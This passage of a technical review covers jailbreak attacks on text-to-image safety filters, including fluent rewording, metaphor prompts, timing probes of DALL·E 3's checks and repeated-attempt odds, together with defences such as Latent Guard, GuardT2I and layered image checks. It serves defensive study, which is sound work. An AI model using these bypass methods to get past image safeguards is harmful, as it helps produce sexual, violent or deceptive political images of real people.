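On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk and Prompting4Debugging averaged about 6%, less than the 8.6% for prompts without an attack. Prompting4Debugging reached 5% against ESD, far below the 67% that Chin and colleagues reported. The two studies selected prompts and defined nudity differently, so the figures can't be compared directly.

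The quick recovery suggests that the erased models had kept much of what they needed to draw the concept. This evidence is less direct than the learned words, because the retraining uses the original model as a teacher, which may put back some of what was lost. To distinguish what the models kept from what the teacher restored, researchers could retrain a model that had never learned the concept and compare how fast it improves.

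This attack needs the original model as a teacher, which also limits the practical threat. The originals of both generators are public, so anyone able to run the attack could make the forbidden picture with the original instead. If a developer published only an erased version, attackers would not have that teacher, but they could still search for learned words, which requires only the erased weights and a few pictures.

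## Trained text filters and fluent rewording

A blocklist misses "mowwly" because it isn't listed, and a perplexity check misses a well-written description of a cat because the English is normal. Developers therefore trained filters to recognise what the user is requesting. The simplest kind is a classifier. Developers collect prompts labelled safe or unsafe and train a language model, often a small one such as DistilBERT, to score the unsafe ones higher. The service then refuses any prompt that scores above a threshold.

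A classifier of this kind was the only filter on Stable Diffusion that stopped a sizeable share of SneakyPrompt's attacks. But a classifier's performance can vary a lot with the attack. *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested several classifiers on prompts that earlier attack teams had released. OpenAI's moderation tool scored a random SneakyPrompt prompt higher than a random harmless one 98.5% of the time, but did so only 73% of the time for MMA-Diffusion's garbled prompts.

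A filter set to catch more attacks also refuses more harmless prompts. When Yang and colleagues set each filter's threshold to catch 95% of the adversarial prompts, OpenAI's tool flagged 27.55% of harmless prompts, averaged over six sets of attacks. An open-source classifier flagged 79%.

### Latent Guard

These classifiers process the prompt with their own encoder, which may represent a strange word quite differently from the generator's encoder. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) uses the generator's text encoder instead. It keeps a list of forbidden concepts, as a blocklist does, but checks for them in the prompt's embedding.

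CLIP's raw embeddings aren't good enough for this, because the other words in a prompt affect them too much. Latent Guard therefore adds a small trained layer that gives more weight to the tokens most relevant to the concept it is checking. With $h_c$ for the embedding of concept $c$, and $h_p^{(c)}$ for the prompt's embedding weighted for that concept, the filter refuses the prompt if

$$\max_c\ \cos\big(h_c,\,h_p^{(c)}\big)>\tau$$

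where $\tau$ is the threshold. To train the layer, the team had a language model write unsafe prompts about 578 concepts, then rewrite each one without the concept. For the cat-free service, "a cat asleep on a windowsill" might be paired with "a dog asleep on a windowsill". Training pulls the first towards "cat" and pushes the second away. These harmless twins matter a great deal. Without them, the filter was barely better than chance at recognising synonyms.

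The table gives the share of prompts that each filter classified correctly. Half of the prompts were safe, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Filter | Listed concept in the prompt | Synonym instead | Optimised tokens instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| General language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

Liu and colleagues report accuracy, not false alarms, but the table puts a limit on them. If a filter catches a share $d$ of the unsafe prompts and wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the safe ones, its accuracy on a balanced test is

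$$\frac{d+(1-f)}{2}$$

An accuracy of 86.8% means that Latent Guard's false alarm rate $f$ was 73.6 percentage points below its detection rate $d$, or $f=d-0.736$. If it caught 95% of the prompts in the first column, it also refused about 21% of the safe ones. The false alarm rate can't have been above 26.4%, the value it would have if Latent Guard caught every prompt in that column. Many of the safe prompts closely resembled unsafe ones, so ordinary prompts would probably cause fewer false alarms.

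All three tests used the same safe prompts and the same threshold, so the drop from 86.8% to 82.8% must come from missed attacks. Replacing the concept with a synonym lowered Latent Guard's detection rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with 51 for the blocklist.

Accuracy fell to 79.4% on a set of prompts from another source and to 70.1% on I2P prompts mixed with harmless captions. The filter also still depends on its list of concepts. When the team kept only a tenth of them, accuracy on the first set fell from 79.4% to 54.8%. But a company can add a concept without retraining, and checking a prompt against all 578 concepts takes about a millisecond.

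### GuardT2I

GuardT2I uses a language model trained to turn the generator's text embedding back into a sentence. Some of its developers had also built MMA-Diffusion. An ordinary prompt should come back almost unchanged. In one example, "A rose pattern with many different flowers" came back with "and roses" at the end. If "mowwly" works on the generator because its embedding resembles that of "cat", the sentence that comes back may well mention a cat.

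The filter then looks for 25 forbidden words in the recovered sentence and measures how similar that sentence is to what the user typed. On four sets of attacks, the similarity check alone ranked adversarial prompts above harmless ones 95% of the time, compared with 60% for the word check alone and 96% for the two together. The language model learned from 10 million ordinary image captions, so it needed no examples of attacks.

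At the setting that catches 95% of attacks, GuardT2I wrongly flagged an average of 19.26% of harmless prompts, fewer than OpenAI's tool. The rate ranged from 0.35% for Ring-A-Bell to 41.67% for Prompting4Debugging. If one prompt in 1,000 asks for a cat, as in the blocklist example, a filter with the average rate would refuse about 200 harmless prompts for every cat request it stopped. To refuse fewer harmless prompts, a company would have to accept more missed attacks. With false alarms held to 5%, an average of 11.68% of attacks got through on the five sets tested.

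Yang and colleagues also attacked their own filter, GuardT2I, assuming an attacker who knows everything about it. They added passing the filter as a second goal in MMA-Diffusion's search and varied that goal's weight. At a weight of 0.2, 33% of prompts passed and 36% of those produced an unsafe picture, an overall success rate of 12%. At 0.8, 71% passed but only 13% of those produced an unsafe picture, or 9% overall. The highest success rate was 16%, and doubling the search time to about half an hour per prompt raised it to 24%.

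The search has to keep the embedding close to the forbidden subject, but the typed text has to match a plain reading of that embedding. These goals conflict, which is good evidence that the defence works against attacks that look for strange tokens. *AEIOU* (2024), which describes another defence, points out that resistance to one family of attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

### Language models as filters

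A company can also use a general language model to check whether a prompt is acceptable. *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (Deng and Chen, 2023) describes DALL·E 3 and Midjourney V6 as doing this. Such a filter can refuse a prompt for being nonsense as well as for being unsafe, so a string like "mowwly" may make a refusal more likely. This may be why the language model in the Latent Guard test did better on optimised tokens than on prompts that named the unsafe concept. The language model took 0.38 seconds per prompt, far longer than Latent Guard.

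Attackers responded with fluent prompts, which have low perplexity and need not contain any blocklisted word. Language models can write such prompts quickly. *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reported an average perplexity of 33,989 for Ring-A-Bell prompts, 6,474 for MMA-Diffusion and 882 for SneakyPrompt. The paper's own prompts, which a language model had reworded, averaged 185. Each took about 5.5 seconds to write, compared with 30 minutes for MMA-Diffusion.

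### Three kinds of fluent prompt

Huang and colleagues replace a forbidden word with a harmless phrase for something that looks similar, which automates the visual synonyms that people had been writing by hand. Deng and Chen's Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA) describes the people, objects and background of a scene separately and in neutral terms. The attack in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) conveys the subject through figurative language and relies on the generator to interpret it.

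Huang and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.5% across six systems, where success means only that a prompt passed the safeguards. All five attacks in the comparison scored 100% on one of the six, the open model SDXL, which suggests that it had no text filter. Without SDXL, the average is about 90%. In a larger test with 1,000 prompts, DALL·E 3 let through 98% of those about illegal acts but only 60.5% of the sexual ones.

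DACA's published success rates are bypass rates too. When GPT-4 wrote the prompts, 74.8% passed on DALL·E 3 and 64% on Midjourney V6, though the Midjourney test used only 25 prompts. Sexual prompts again had the lowest pass rates, at 44% and 40% respectively. DACA's prompts can also be very long. When Huang and colleagues tried them on Hunyuan, a Chinese service that accepted at most 256 tokens, only 2% got through.

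The metaphor study also checked the pictures. On DALL·E 3, 95% of its prompts passed, and 63% or 78% produced an unsafe picture, depending on the judge. For SneakyPrompt, 73% passed and 40% or 55% produced an unsafe picture. The test used only 40 starting prompts. For each one, the metaphor attack had up to 49 candidates and chose among them using the service's responses, which took about seven queries on average. DACA and description by appearance don't use such feedback, so comparisons with them favour the metaphor attack.

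A strong language model doesn't reliably spot harmful prompts that have been fluently reworded. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether prompts contained harmful content, and it did not flag 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of the reworded versions. Some of the rewordings may have toned down the request as well as disguising it, so some of these results may not be mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues had four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, estimate how likely prompts were to be sexual. Openly sexual prompts scored near 1 and safe ones near 0, but metaphorical prompts averaged between 0.2 and 0.7. A low threshold would have caught many of the metaphorical prompts, but it might also block innocent prompts written in a poetic style. The study's safe prompts didn't test this, because they were plain descriptions with the sexual details removed.

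Attackers can write fluent prompts without a language model. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) report success rates of up to 74.47% for ordinary-language rewordings that required no technical skill.

### The Filter-Generator Discrepancy

*Mind the Gap*, published by Li and colleagues in August 2026, gives a general explanation of why rewording works. The filter checks whether a prompt is allowed, while the generator turns the same prompt into an image, and the two usually have different tokenizers and encoders. A change to the prompt can therefore affect one much more than the other, which the team calls the Filter-Generator Discrepancy.

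Let $A_F(x,c)$ be how recognisable a visual concept $c$ is to the filter in prompt $x$, and $A_G(x,c)$ how recognisable it is to the generator. The ideal change turns $x$ into a prompt $x'$ for which

$$A_F(x',c)\ll A_F(x,c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_G(x',c)\approx A_G(x,c)$$

On the cat-free service, the filter would no longer recognise the cat but the generator would still draw it.

Nobody can measure these quantities directly on a closed service, so Li and colleagues estimated them with surrogate models, which makes theirs a transfer attack. They used a small classifier and a language model as stand-ins for the filter and took the higher of the two risk scores, which helped prevent overfitting to either one. A search that used only the classifier worked well against a similar filter but poorly against one based on a language model, and vice versa.

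The team compared attacks using 150 unsafe prompts, with a DistilBERT classifier screening prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used two automatic checks to assess the pictures, and the table gives both results where these disagreed. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of prompts that passed the classifier and whose first picture was unsafe, out of all prompts that passed.

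| Attack | Bypass rate | First picture unsafe | At least one of four unsafe | Unsafe among prompts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 2.67% | 2.67% | 2.67% | 100% |
| SneakyPrompt | 33.33% | 13–14% | 17–21% | 40–42% |
| DACA (division into parts) | 34.00% | 2–5% | 7–9% | 6–14% |
| Description by appearance | 60.67% | 22% | 27–29% | 36% |
| Li and colleagues' attack | 75.33% | 43–44% | 50–53% | 57–58% |

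Only four of MMA-Diffusion's 150 prompts got past the filter, but all four produced an unsafe picture, because the attack keeps each prompt's embedding close to that of the forbidden caption. DACA got 51 prompts through, but most of them no longer conveyed the original subject, as when a list of a cat's features produces a picture of a fox.

Li and colleagues also attribute the gap to the many rewordings that keep enough of the text to be plausible but lose the visual concept. *GenBreak*, which introduces another attack based on a language model, also finds that earlier methods tend either to get caught or to produce pictures that aren't really harmful. Other possible reasons are that some of the original prompts might not have produced an unsafe picture every time even without a filter, and that the automatic judges make mistakes.

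The attacks ranked differently against ShieldGemma, a safety filter built on Google's language model Gemma. The bypass rate fell from 75% to 49% for Li and colleagues' attack and from 61% to 37% for description by appearance. Li and colleagues describe ShieldGemma as consistently harder to get past, but their table contains two exceptions: the rate rose from 34% to 59% for DACA and from 3% to 32% for MMA-Diffusion. With ShieldGemma on Stable Diffusion 1.5, MMA-Diffusion's first picture was unsafe 28% to 30% of the time, slightly more often than for Li and colleagues' attack. A language model that reads whole sentences can therefore be worse than a small classifier at stopping garbled text.

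The ShieldGemma results also help answer the open question of whether garbled prompts still work on generators that use more than CLIP to read text. MMA-Diffusion's rate fell from about 29% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which adds a T5 encoder. The rate for description by appearance hardly changed, going from 15–17% to 13–14%. Readable prompts don't depend on how one particular encoder reads text, so attackers who write them are affected less when a company changes its generator.

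### Whether a shared encoder closes the gap

Li and colleagues suggest that developers align the representations of the filter and the generator. Latent Guard and GuardT2I already work from the generator's embedding, so they partly test this idea. The metaphor study placed Latent Guard, GuardT2I and an ordinary text classifier in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked them using I2P prompts about sex, violence, disturbing scenes and illegal acts. The table gives bypass rates for six of the seven attacks the study compared.

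| Attack | Text classifier | Latent Guard | GuardT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 5% | 87% | 55% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 8% | 83% | 68% |
| SneakyPrompt | 67% | 88% | 18% |
| Description by appearance | 8% | 100% | 78% |
| DACA | 33% | 99% | 79% |
| Metaphor | 94% | 100% | 91% |

Sharing the encoder wasn't enough. Latent Guard stopped very little, perhaps because I2P prompts rarely name an unsafe concept. It had also done worst on I2P in its developers' tests. GuardT2I let through far more of MMA-Diffusion's prompts than it had in its developers' tests, but the two tests used different starting prompts and may have used different thresholds.

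The ordinary classifier looks best against most attacks, but a classifier can achieve low bypass rates by refusing many harmless prompts too, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of those each filter refused. The results also depend heavily on the test. Description by appearance got 8% of its prompts past this classifier, compared with 61% past the DistilBERT filter in Li and colleagues' study.

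GuardT2I struggles with fluent prompts, plausibly because it shares the image model's text encoder but lacks the denoising network that turns the text into a picture. If a user describes a cat without naming it, the embedding represents that description, and GuardT2I turns it back into roughly the same description. The result contains no forbidden word and matches what the user typed, so both checks pass. The cat appears only later, when the denoising network produces the picture.

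A filter that shares the generator's text encoder may work better if its training examples include reworded prompts. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small classifier on the embedding of the end-of-text token, where CLIP gathers the meaning of the whole prompt. The examples included 9,275 harmless prompts, 8,585 that express unsafe ideas indirectly, and 2,000 from MMA-Diffusion. The measured distance from the harmless group of embeddings was 0.993 for MMA-Diffusion's prompts and 0.496 for the indirect ones. Fluent rewording therefore makes a prompt harder to distinguish from a harmless one, even in the generator's own embedding space.

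SafeGuider still kept attack success at or below 5.48%, including for attacks missing from its training data. Instead of refusing a prompt it classifies as unsafe, it removes tokens until the rest seems safe and generates a picture from that. Qi and colleagues report that every harmless prompt still produced a picture, but some of those prompts may have been wrongly flagged and altered. A user who asked for a fox might then get a picture of something else. The attacks the team discusses don't include DACA or metaphor.

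*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) trains an extra layer on top of the text embedding, compares the prompt with groups of stored examples instead of single concepts, and suppresses only the unsafe part of the picture. Because it doesn't openly reject prompts, attackers have a harder time finding the filter's boundary.

Training on examples might work for metaphor too. Zhang and colleagues plotted two text classifiers' embeddings of their prompts, and the metaphorical prompts formed a group apart from both the safe and the openly sexual ones. They think this is why the classifiers missed them. But a classifier could learn to recognise that group, at least until attackers change their style. Developers would have to include innocent figurative prompts in the training data, or the filter might learn to block those too.

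A filter could also judge a prompt by the picture it is likely to produce. In these tests, the language models were asked about the text instead. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues asked their four models about sexual meaning. A fairer test would have the same model first describe the likely picture and then apply the rules to that description. Given a prompt about a curled-up animal with whiskers, for example, the model might first answer "cat". The test would include both reworded prompts and harmless ones with similar wording.

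Even a perfect text filter couldn't always predict whether a prompt would produce an unsafe image. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same metaphorical prompt with different random noise, some pictures contained nudity and others didn't. They suggest monitoring the denoising process for signs of unsafe content and stopping it before the picture is complete.

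## Systems that rewrite the prompt and review the image

DALL·E 3, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, replaces the user's text, whereas a prompt filter can only accept or refuse it. The user asks ChatGPT for a picture in ordinary language, GPT-4 turns the request into a more detailed prompt, and the generator receives only that prompt.

OpenAI had prompts rewritten partly because detailed prompts give better pictures, and partly to enforce its rules. According to OpenAI, the rewriting removes the names of public figures, describes branded objects in generic terms, and adds details about people the user didn't describe. ChatGPT can also refuse to write a prompt, and the blocklists, text classifiers and image checker remain in place.

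On the cat-free service, the language model might turn "a cat asleep on a windowsill" into a description of a cushion on a sunny windowsill, so the user gets a picture instead of a refusal. Rewriting should also disrupt attacks that depend on exact tokens. "Mowwly" works because its fragments reach the generator's encoder, which they won't if the language model replaces the word.

A careless rewrite can produce the same kind of prompt an attacker would write. If the language model removes the word "cat" but otherwise follows the request, it may substitute a visual synonym, such as "a small furry animal with whiskers and pointed ears", and the generator will probably draw a cat.

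Rewriting can also spoil harmless requests. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases or go against what the user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human.

DALL·E 3 also tries again when its image checker detects sexual content. The system resubmits the prompt with a special flag, and the same checker then steers the denoising away from such content. OpenAI built this for innocent prompts that produced suggestive pictures. On a test set of such prompts, the rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7% in the launch version.

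### How much the rewriting softened prompts

Villa and colleagues, who had timed DALL·E 2's refusals, also measured what the rewriting did to unsafe requests. DALL·E 3's programming interface returned the rewritten prompt along with the picture, so they could compare it with the original. They ran both texts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of 11 kinds of harm. With $M_O$ for the original's list of scores and $M_R$ for the rewritten prompt's, the change in toxicity is

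$$\frac{\|M_R\|-\|M_O\|}{\|M_O\|}\times100\%$$

where the bars stand for the length of the list as a vector. Suppose there are only two kinds of harm, and the scores fall from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.09, 0.12). The length falls from 1 to 0.15, a change of −85%. The cosine similarity between the two lists is still 1, so the prompt has the same theme but a milder tone.

The team sent 42 English prompts with three different introductions, and DALL·E 3 accepted 33 prompts in total. Among those, the toxicity score fell by a median of 83.72% and a mean of 64.46%. The mean is lower because the rewriting softened some prompts much less than others.

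These figures measure only the prompt text. In one published example, the rewritten prompt still asked for a starving child with visible fractures, but it added a request for empathy and a sense of humanity, and its toxicity score fell by almost 98%. The picture might be just as disturbing, since many I2P prompts with low toxicity scores produced disturbing images.

### The order of the checks

Villa and colleagues used timing again to work out at what stage DALL·E 3 refuses a request. Most refusals came within five seconds. A smaller group came after about 12.5 seconds, slightly longer than successful requests most often took, which suggests the system had made a picture and then rejected it.

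DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with less than 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. DALL·E 3 also sometimes refused a prompt and then accepted the same prompt. Both observations make sense if the language model, whose output varies between runs, rewrites the prompt before the text filter checks it. Resubmitting a refused prompt can therefore succeed in a system like this.

The process was easier to observe on ChatGPT's website, which sent the rewritten prompt to the user's browser as the language model wrote it, although the page never displayed it. This let the team time the rewriting and the drawing separately. In 362 measurements, a cut-off of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages almost perfectly. Of the 40 error messages the team then collected, those that mentioned the content policy generally came early, while another type always came after the cut-off, when an image check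 would run. The team reported the leak of the rewritten prompts to OpenAI, which acknowledged it.

DALL·E 3's text filter also differed from DALL·E 2's. When the team sent 84 prompts to both systems, DALL·E 3 alone refused 11 and DALL·E 2 alone refused 8. DALL·E 2 also refused 23 of 100 rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had turned into pictures.

### Gaps between the language model and the generator

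A prompt now had to pass through two models that might interpret it differently. Villa and colleagues found that the language model took account of negated phrases, while the generator largely ignored the negation. Less common languages were another weakness, because the safety training of language models relies heavily on English.

They proposed six countermeasures. Two of them, delaying refusals and storing refused prompts, also apply to DALL·E 2. To close the language gap, they suggested translating each request into a well-supported language before checking it. They also wanted companies to limit what the website sends to the browser, and to give older models the same safeguards as new ones so that attackers couldn't learn by comparing the two.

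The last proposal is to hide the rewritten prompt, because an attacker who can read it learns what the language model removed and what it let through. Instructing the model to keep the prompt secret isn't enough, since a clever request may still get the model to reveal it. The team suggested deleting the rewritten prompt from the conversation as soon as the generator has used it. The drawback is that ordinary users who want to know why their picture contains things they didn't ask for can't read the prompt either.

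### The safeguards of ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, describes several checks on each request. Text classifiers first decide whether to refuse it. If they accept it, what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model checks everything that goes into the image generator, including any pictures the user has uploaded. The same model then checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI trained this model on text and images to reason about its content policies, while the DALL·E 3 checker scored each picture for sexual content.

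A checker may need to reason to catch pictures, such as infographics, that could help a beginner make dangerous biological substances. These pictures need not look violent or sexual, so the checker has to understand their text and diagrams. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for such pictures, and in a few cases a bioweapons expert judged the results accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI wrote a new, separate policy for these images and tested the reasoning model on 772 of them. It reports that the model did about as well as its similar checks on text, but doesn't give the figures.

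Images 2.0 has two modes. Instant mode produces a picture directly, while thinking mode can first reason about the request, search the web and use other tools.

### What each layer caught

OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. To compare the layers, it counted how many pictures from the same set each would have caught, including those whose requests the prompt layer would normally have stopped. Another AI model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus.

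In instant mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures (22.0%) broke the rules. The prompt layer caught 529 of these (77.2%) and the image layer caught 598 (87.3%), with 469 caught by both. Together the layers caught 658 (96.1%) and missed 27.

| Rule-breaking pictures | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
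| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Total | 685 | 464 |

If the two layers made their mistakes independently, the share that both miss would be the product of their separate miss rates. For instant mode, that gives

$$(1-0.772)\times(1-0.873)\approx0.029$$

so the layers together would have caught 97.1%, and about 20 pictures would have got through instead of 27. The misses therefore overlap slightly. The prompt layer caught 78% of the pictures that the image layer also caught, but only 69% of those that the image layer missed. Some requests are evidently harder for both, perhaps because the rule itself is unclear in those cases. The evidence for an overlap is weak, though, since independent layers would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty.

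The prompt layer caught 529 pictures, but the image layer would have stopped 469 of them anyway. The prompt layer alone caught the other 60, or 8.8% of the total. That still matters, because without it the number of missed pictures would have risen from 27 to 87. Refusing a request early also saves the computation needed to make the picture.

OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless requests these layers refuse, so the catch rates alone don't show how well the layers tell forbidden requests from permitted ones.

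### Why thinking mode makes fewer bad pictures

In thinking mode, 464 of 6,944 pictures (6.7%) broke the rules. OpenAI ran the prompts more than once because the first run produced too few violations to test the filters on. The company attributes the lower rate to a training method called safe completions, which teaches the model to turn a harmful request into a safe one and answer that. On the cat-free service, a model trained this way might respond to a request for a cat by drawing the windowsill with a sleeping rabbit. The method has the same purpose as the rewriting in DALL·E 3, but OpenAI trained the model to do it.

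Each layer did worse on the bad pictures that remained. The prompt layer caught 47.8% of them, the image layer 76.9%, and the two together 87.5%. Independent layers with these catch rates would have caught about 88% together, so in this mode the misses hardly overlap more than they would by chance.

A plausible reason is that the model had already dealt with the obvious requests. If it makes a plainly forbidden request safe, that request doesn't produce any of the 464 pictures on which OpenAI measured the filters. The remaining pictures come from requests that the model misjudged, which the filters may also handle poorly.

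The filters' higher miss rate in thinking mode nearly cancels that mode's advantage. In instant mode, 22.0% of pictures broke the rules and the filters missed 3.9% of those, so 0.87% of all attempts got through. In thinking mode, 6.7% broke the rules and the filters missed 12.5% of those, so 0.84% got through. If the filters had worked as well in thinking mode as in instant mode, only about 0.26% would have got through. A developer therefore can't estimate the benefit of a new safeguard just by combining its success rate with those of the existing ones, because the new one may mostly stop attempts that the others would have stopped anyway.

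### Fifty attempts

OpenAI summarises the instant-mode result as 99.1% safe outputs. For an attacker, the more useful figure is the other 0.9%, because nothing in that percentage limits the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance of 27/3,112 of producing a forbidden picture, the chance of at least one in 50 attempts is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{27}{3{,}112}\right)^{50}\approx0.35$$

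The probability of at least one success passes one half after 80 attempts. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 27 pictures. From random variation alone, the true success rate per attempt could be about 0.6% to 1.3%, which would give a 25% to 47% probability of at least one success in 50 attempts.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. That would be about right for someone who submits 50 prompts picked at random from a large collection like OpenAI's, but it may be wrong for someone who submits one prompt 50 times. Suppose 27 of the 3,112 prompts always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picked one at random would still have only a 0.87% chance of success after submitting it 50 times. The real chance is probably between 0.87% and the calculated figure, since the rewriting and the generator both involve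 randomness.

Attackers can also do better than 35%, because they don't have to pick prompts at random; SneakyPrompt, for example, used each refusal to choose its next wording. But the calculation counts any forbidden picture as a success, while an attacker usually wants a particular one.

Even a small failure rate matters at OpenAI's scale. If one in 10,000 of the 4 billion pictures people make each week came from a prompt as hostile as those in the test, there would be 400,000 such attempts. At a failure rate of 0.87%, about 3,500 forbidden pictures would get through. The one-in-10,000 share is hypothetical, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

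### Watching the account

The layers described so far check one request at a time, but an attacker who needs 50 attempts leaves a record. In the instant-mode test, the filters blocked about 24 forbidden pictures for each one they missed. A company that counts these blocks can close the account before the attacker succeeds.

Suppose the service suspends an account after five blocked pictures. Each forbidden picture has a 658/685 chance of being one that the filters stop, so the chance that at least one gets through before the fifth block is

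$$1-\left(\frac{658}{685}\right)^5\approx0.18$$

The suspension would come after about 24 attempts on average. It might come sooner in the real system, because the prompt layer probably also refuses some requests that would have produced harmless pictures, and those refusals would count toward the suspension.

The same rule would work less well in thinking mode. The filters there stopped only seven forbidden pictures for each one they missed, so the attacker's chance of getting one through before the fifth block would be about 49%, over about 86 attempts. When the model quietly turns a forbidden request into a safe picture, nothing gets blocked, so the company would have to count those requests as well.

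Attackers can also open new accounts. If each account has an 18% chance of success, three accounts give about a 45% chance of at least one success. Villa and colleagues suggested looking for runs of very similar requests in which refusals and successes alternate. They noted that a well-funded attacker can spread the requests over many accounts or internet addresses, and that storing and comparing people's prompts creates privacy risks.

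OpenAI says it monitors use of Images 2.0 during and after generation, but it describes account suspension only for biological misuse. In those cases, reasoning models and human reviewers look for ongoing patterns, and OpenAI sometimes suspends the account. Its published tests cover single requests, so they don't measure how much this monitoring reduces repeated attempts.

### ChatGPT Images 2.5 and 2.6

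The safeguards of ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, follow the same plan with two changes. A language model now does the first check on the request. The system also analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt, because an edit can be harmful even when the picture and the instruction are each harmless alone. On the cat-free service, a photograph of a basket and the instruction "fill it with what is in the other photo" might both pass if checked separately, even though the other photo shows kittens.

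In September, OpenAI tested two versions of the model, called Sunburst and Flare, on prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures. Unsafe pictures got through in 1.09% of attempts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare, and 1.64% with Images 2.0, which OpenAI included for comparison. The differences between the new versions and Images 2.0 were not statistically significant. Images 2.0 had let through 0.87% in April, so the September test was different, and probably harder. Results from the two tests therefore aren't directly comparable.

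OpenAI didn't publish separate catch rates for the prompt and image layers this time, but it did give results by category. The table shows some of them for Sunburst.

| Category | Safe picture | Request or picture blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
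| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

For sexual prompts, the model rarely answered with a safe picture, so the protection came almost entirely from the filters, which blocked more than 99% of the remaining cases. For prompts about wrongdoing, the model gave a safe picture much more often, but when it didn't, an unsafe picture got through 22% of the time. A picture that helps someone commit a crime may look ordinary and so be harder to recognise than nudity.

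The zero failure rate for extremism is limited evidence of safety, because the published percentages imply that this category had only 39 prompts. A system with a true failure rate of 7% would have about a 6% chance of handling that many without a failure.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the page where the company collects these documents, also lists a system card for Images 2.6, which came out in November.

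### Political images

An outside study shows another limitation of choosing the test prompts in advance. In *PC2*, a paper for the security conference CCS, Choi, Seo and colleagues (2026) tried to make ChatGPT produce realistic pictures of well-known politicians in invented and inflammatory situations. They wrote 240 prompts about 36 public figures, and ChatGPT refused all 240 as written.

The team then reworked the same prompts with an automated attack, which succeeded for 86.25% of them with GPT-4o, 68.33% with GPT-5 and 76.25% with GPT-5.1. This measure is stricter than a bypass rate because people checked that each picture kept the political meaning and showed a recognisable likeness of the right person. All three chat models used the same image generator, so the differences can't be due to the generator alone.

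The kind of fluent rewording that got past text filters did badly here. On the 121 prompts that involved an object or gesture, DACA succeeded 0% of the time, description by appearance 5%, and the new attack 88%. DACA's prompts usually produced an anonymous person instead of a recognizable president. Replacing a forbidden object with a similar-looking one often removed the political meaning.

The team ran the tests in November 2025, before Images 2.0 existed, and reported the results to OpenAI and Google. The rates may be different now. But a score of zero on the original prompts did not predict the results for the reworked ones, and the 0.35% for political content in OpenAI's September test could also fail to predict how reworked prompts would perform.

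Choi and colleagues also built a defence with two layers. The first, a text check, reduced the attack's success with GPT-4o from 86.25% to 18.33%, or 44 of the 240 prompts. For the second, they added a section on political pictures to the written policy used by an existing image checker. The checker then caught 48% of the attack's images, up from 16%, and wrongly flagged only one of 207 harmless pictures of politicians.

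The image checker caught 16 of the 44 remaining pictures, compared with about 21 if the layers had been independent. This left a final attack success rate of 28 of 240, or 11.67%, rather than 9.6%. The team tested the defence on prompts created without it in place, so an attacker who could adapt to the defence might do better.

### Google's Nano Banana Pro

The same study briefly tested Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model. It produced pictures for 76.67% of the political prompts without any attack, and the attack raised this only to 85.42%. The researchers inferred that Google did little filtering of such prompts at the time. A jailbreak can thus add little because the service already accepts most of the prompts. An older version, Nano Banana, couldn't depict 14 of the 36 politicians, and Midjourney couldn't depict 17. This inability prevents some misuse even without a filter.

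For other subjects, Google's system seems to change the request. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an outside evaluation, found 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results safe on a test set called T2ISafety, compared with 40% for Seedream 4.5, an image model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

The evaluators attribute the different behaviour to how each system handles a risky prompt. Nano Banana Pro quietly modifies it to produce a safer picture, much as DALL·E 3 does. Seedream either blocks the prompt or lets it through, and the resulting images are often highly toxic. Rewriting can therefore make the output less harmful when a filter fails, because the generator may receive a milder request. Both models still handled violent and disturbing content poorly. The 52% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 99.1%, which comes from different prompts and a different judge.

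### The Mindgard reports

In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got ChatGPT to produce sexual and graphically violent pictures using prompts that looked innocent and didn't directly ask for such content. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) relays the main findings. The reports name the chat model, GPT-5.4, but not the image generator. Images 2.0 had been out for about two months by then.

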